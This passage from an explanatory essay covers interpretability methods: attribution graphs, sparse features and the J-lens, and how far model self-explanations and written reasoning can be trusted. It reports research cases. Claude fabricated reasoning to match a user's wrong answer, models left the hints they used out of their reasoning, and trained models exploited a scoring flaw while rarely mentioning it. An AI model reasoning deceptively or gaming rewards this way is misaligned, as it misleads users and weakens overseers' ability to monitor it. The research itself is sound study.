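An account can also match the network on familiar inputs but not on new ones. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to close brackets in the right order, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. They then simplified the part of the network that determines which earlier bracket it attends to.

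One simplification reduced the values that control attention to as few as four dimensions. On familiar patterns of brackets, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified version often differed from it. Another simplification made the network attend to a single earlier bracket instead of spreading its attention over several. This worked well until the brackets were nested more deeply than in training. At those depths, the original was right only about 75% of the time, and the simplified version did slightly better.

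Someone who relied on the first simplification would expect failures that never happen, while someone who relied on the second would miss some real ones. Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger models trained on Java code and tested on other programming languages. The gaps tended to be larger for predictions that depend on one precise feature, such as which bracket is still open, than for those that draw on many local clues.

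No finite set of tests can rule out this problem. A commenter on *A Small Foundational Puzzle for Causal Theories of Mechanistic Interpretability* points out that for any account that holds on the tested inputs, there is another possible model that behaves identically on those inputs but for which the account is wrong on other inputs. The same is true of scientific theories, and scientists respond by testing predictions in conditions where the theory could easily fail. Gao and colleagues did this with their sparse model when they predicted that a long list would make it close too few brackets. An account that survives such a test deserves much more confidence than one that has only matched familiar cases.

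### Sparse features and attribution graphs

The hypotheses so far came from people who already knew how to add numbers or match brackets. Nobody can list in advance the algorithms a large language model might use, so researchers also need ways to discover them. Individual units reveal little because each often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers train a second network to describe the model's activity using many more features than there are units, with only a few active at any time. Many of these sparse features correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas or numbers that end in 6.

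In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for tracing how such features affect one another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, begin by training a substitute for the parts of the model that process each token separately. At each of these parts, they can write the original model's activity m as

m = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + e

where each a is how active a feature is, each d is the pattern of activity that the feature produces, and e is an error term. The error term is whatever the features fail to reproduce.

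For a particular prompt, the researchers add the error terms back and keep the original model's attention fixed. The substitute then gives exactly the same output as the original, and the effect of each feature on later features becomes a simple sum. They draw these effects as an attribution graph, with arrows from the words of the prompt through the features to the output. They remove the weakest parts, group similar features by hand, and check the result by suppressing or boosting features in the original model.

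Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic that is now several generations old. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which helped produce "Austin". They then replaced the Texas features with features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is the same kind of evidence as getting 14 from the adding network. It shows that the model at least partly used the state as an intermediate step.

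The error terms guarantee that the substitute matches the original exactly, so the match would hold even if the features were meaningless. It is more informative to measure how often the substitute picks the same next token as the original without the error terms, which was about half the time for the 18-layer research model in *Circuit Tracing*. The graphs also don't explain why the model attended to some words and not others, because the method copies the attention from the original.

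Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are drawn from these successes, and even they explain only part of what the model did, each for a single prompt or a few similar ones. According to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of the two papers, understanding the graph for a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort.

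### What a model is ready to put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a more recent method for identifying the part of a model's activity closest to language. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output would change if each internal value changed slightly. The J-lens averages these effects over many contexts to find the patterns of activity that make the model more likely to use a given word later. *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), a summary on Deric Bownds's MindBlog, describes these patterns as concepts the model is "poised to verbalize".

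Gurnee and colleagues call these patterns, taken together, the J-space. They compare it with the global workspace, a neuroscience theory that a small part of the brain's activity is available for report and deliberate reasoning while the rest proceeds automatically. In their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discuss the comparison and note that the J-space lies in a band of the model's intermediate layers. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduces a small example on an open model, says that the work does not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

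For explanation, the J-lens has a practical advantage over sparse features because it starts from words. Someone has to work out what a sparse feature means, usually by looking at the texts that activate it. The J-lens could also reveal a concept that affects the model's reasoning but never appears in its answer.

However, the averaging could mislead. Suppose a pattern raises the score of the word "flu" by 2 points in nine contexts and lowers it by 3 in a tenth. The average effect is an increase of 1.5, so a reader relying on it would wrongly think the pattern raised the score in the tenth context. Also, if Gurnee and colleagues are right, most of the model's processing happens outside the J-space. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this processing to the brain activity that adjusts a person's posture while she reads. A reader of the J-space might therefore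 get an accurate account of what the model could report but learn little about the processing that produced it.

### Carrying the one

The best-known example of a model misdescribing its own processing also comes from Lindsey and colleagues. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. The attribution graph showed two parallel paths. One estimated the sum at roughly 92. The other used only the last digits, applying a learned rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

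When asked how it got the answer, Claude said it had used the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The graph showed no such procedure. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to describe addition from explanations people had written, but learned to add differently because it had to produce the right numbers directly.

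The researchers had evidence to support their simple account. When they suppressed features in the two paths, the model's answers changed broadly as they expected. The feature for last digits of 6 and 9 was also active in quite different texts, such as journal citations in which the model had to work out a year from a volume number.

Claude's explanation is still an excellent reason to believe that the answer is 95, because anyone can check it. It is wrong only about how Claude reached the answer. Someone who believed it might expect Claude to be off by ten only when a sum requires carrying, but a poor estimate could cause the same mistake in any sum.

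### Does the reasoning match the answer?

Claude explained the addition after it had answered, but reasoning that a model writes before its answer can mislead too. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by five and round down, and told it that the user had got 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8, so the answer was 4. The graph showed that it had worked backwards from the user's answer to a cosine that would fit. The cosine is about 0.755, so the correct answer is 3.

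Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic measured how common such omissions are in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. Some hints were harmless, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer, while others were more worrying, such as an answer apparently obtained through unauthorised access. When a model changed its answer to the one in the hint, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. They then calculated how often it did, correcting for answers that would have changed by chance.

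Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. For the more worrying hints, the figures were 20% and 29%. Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average, so the models had not left it out to save space. Further training that rewarded correct answers made the reasoning more faithful at first, but faithfulness levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

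In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues trained models in settings where they could earn rewards by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The models learned to exploit it on more than 99% of prompts. In five of the six settings, they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

These rates show that the reasoning is incomplete. It can still be good evidence of a problem, but it is nearly useless for ruling one out. Suppose a model uses a hint on 40 of 100 questions, mentions it in 10 of those 40, and never mentions a hint it did not use. If the reasoning mentions the hint, we can be sure that the model used it. If it doesn't, the probability that the model used the hint falls only from 40% to 33%, because the model used it in 30 of the 90 cases where the reasoning doesn't mention it.

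The hints were also so easy to use that a model could copy the answer without writing anything down. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in August 2025 that written reasoning is much more revealing when a task is too hard for the model to do without it. When METR repeated the hint experiments with clues that took several steps to decode, the models' reasoning nearly always showed them using the clue. This is reassuring about long and difficult plans, but less so about a bias that can change an answer in one step. A model that could do more without writing would also reveal less. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released that month, is harder to monitor.

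### How much of a powerful model do these accounts cover?

The evidence supports simple accounts of particular things that powerful models do. If a flu system built on a language model had features for respiratory infection, and suppressing them changed the diagnosis, the doctor would have good reason to believe that those features contributed to it. She would have much less reason to believe that nothing else did, because the account's error terms and its omission of attention could hide other influences. She also could not learn directly from this experiment whether the patient has flu.

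Nobody has produced a comparably simple account of a whole language model, and there may not be one. A model that can name every state capital must store them somewhere, and an accurate description of it can't leave them all out. Researchers might hope instead for a collection of short accounts, each with a range over which it has been tested. The compact proofs for networks that pick the largest of four numbers suggest how demanding a complete account would be.

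Some of this work may take researchers less time if AI models can do it. But a model's description of another model could be as fluent and as wrong as Claude's account of carrying the one. To test the description, researchers would still have to change something inside the network and see whether the output changed as predicted.
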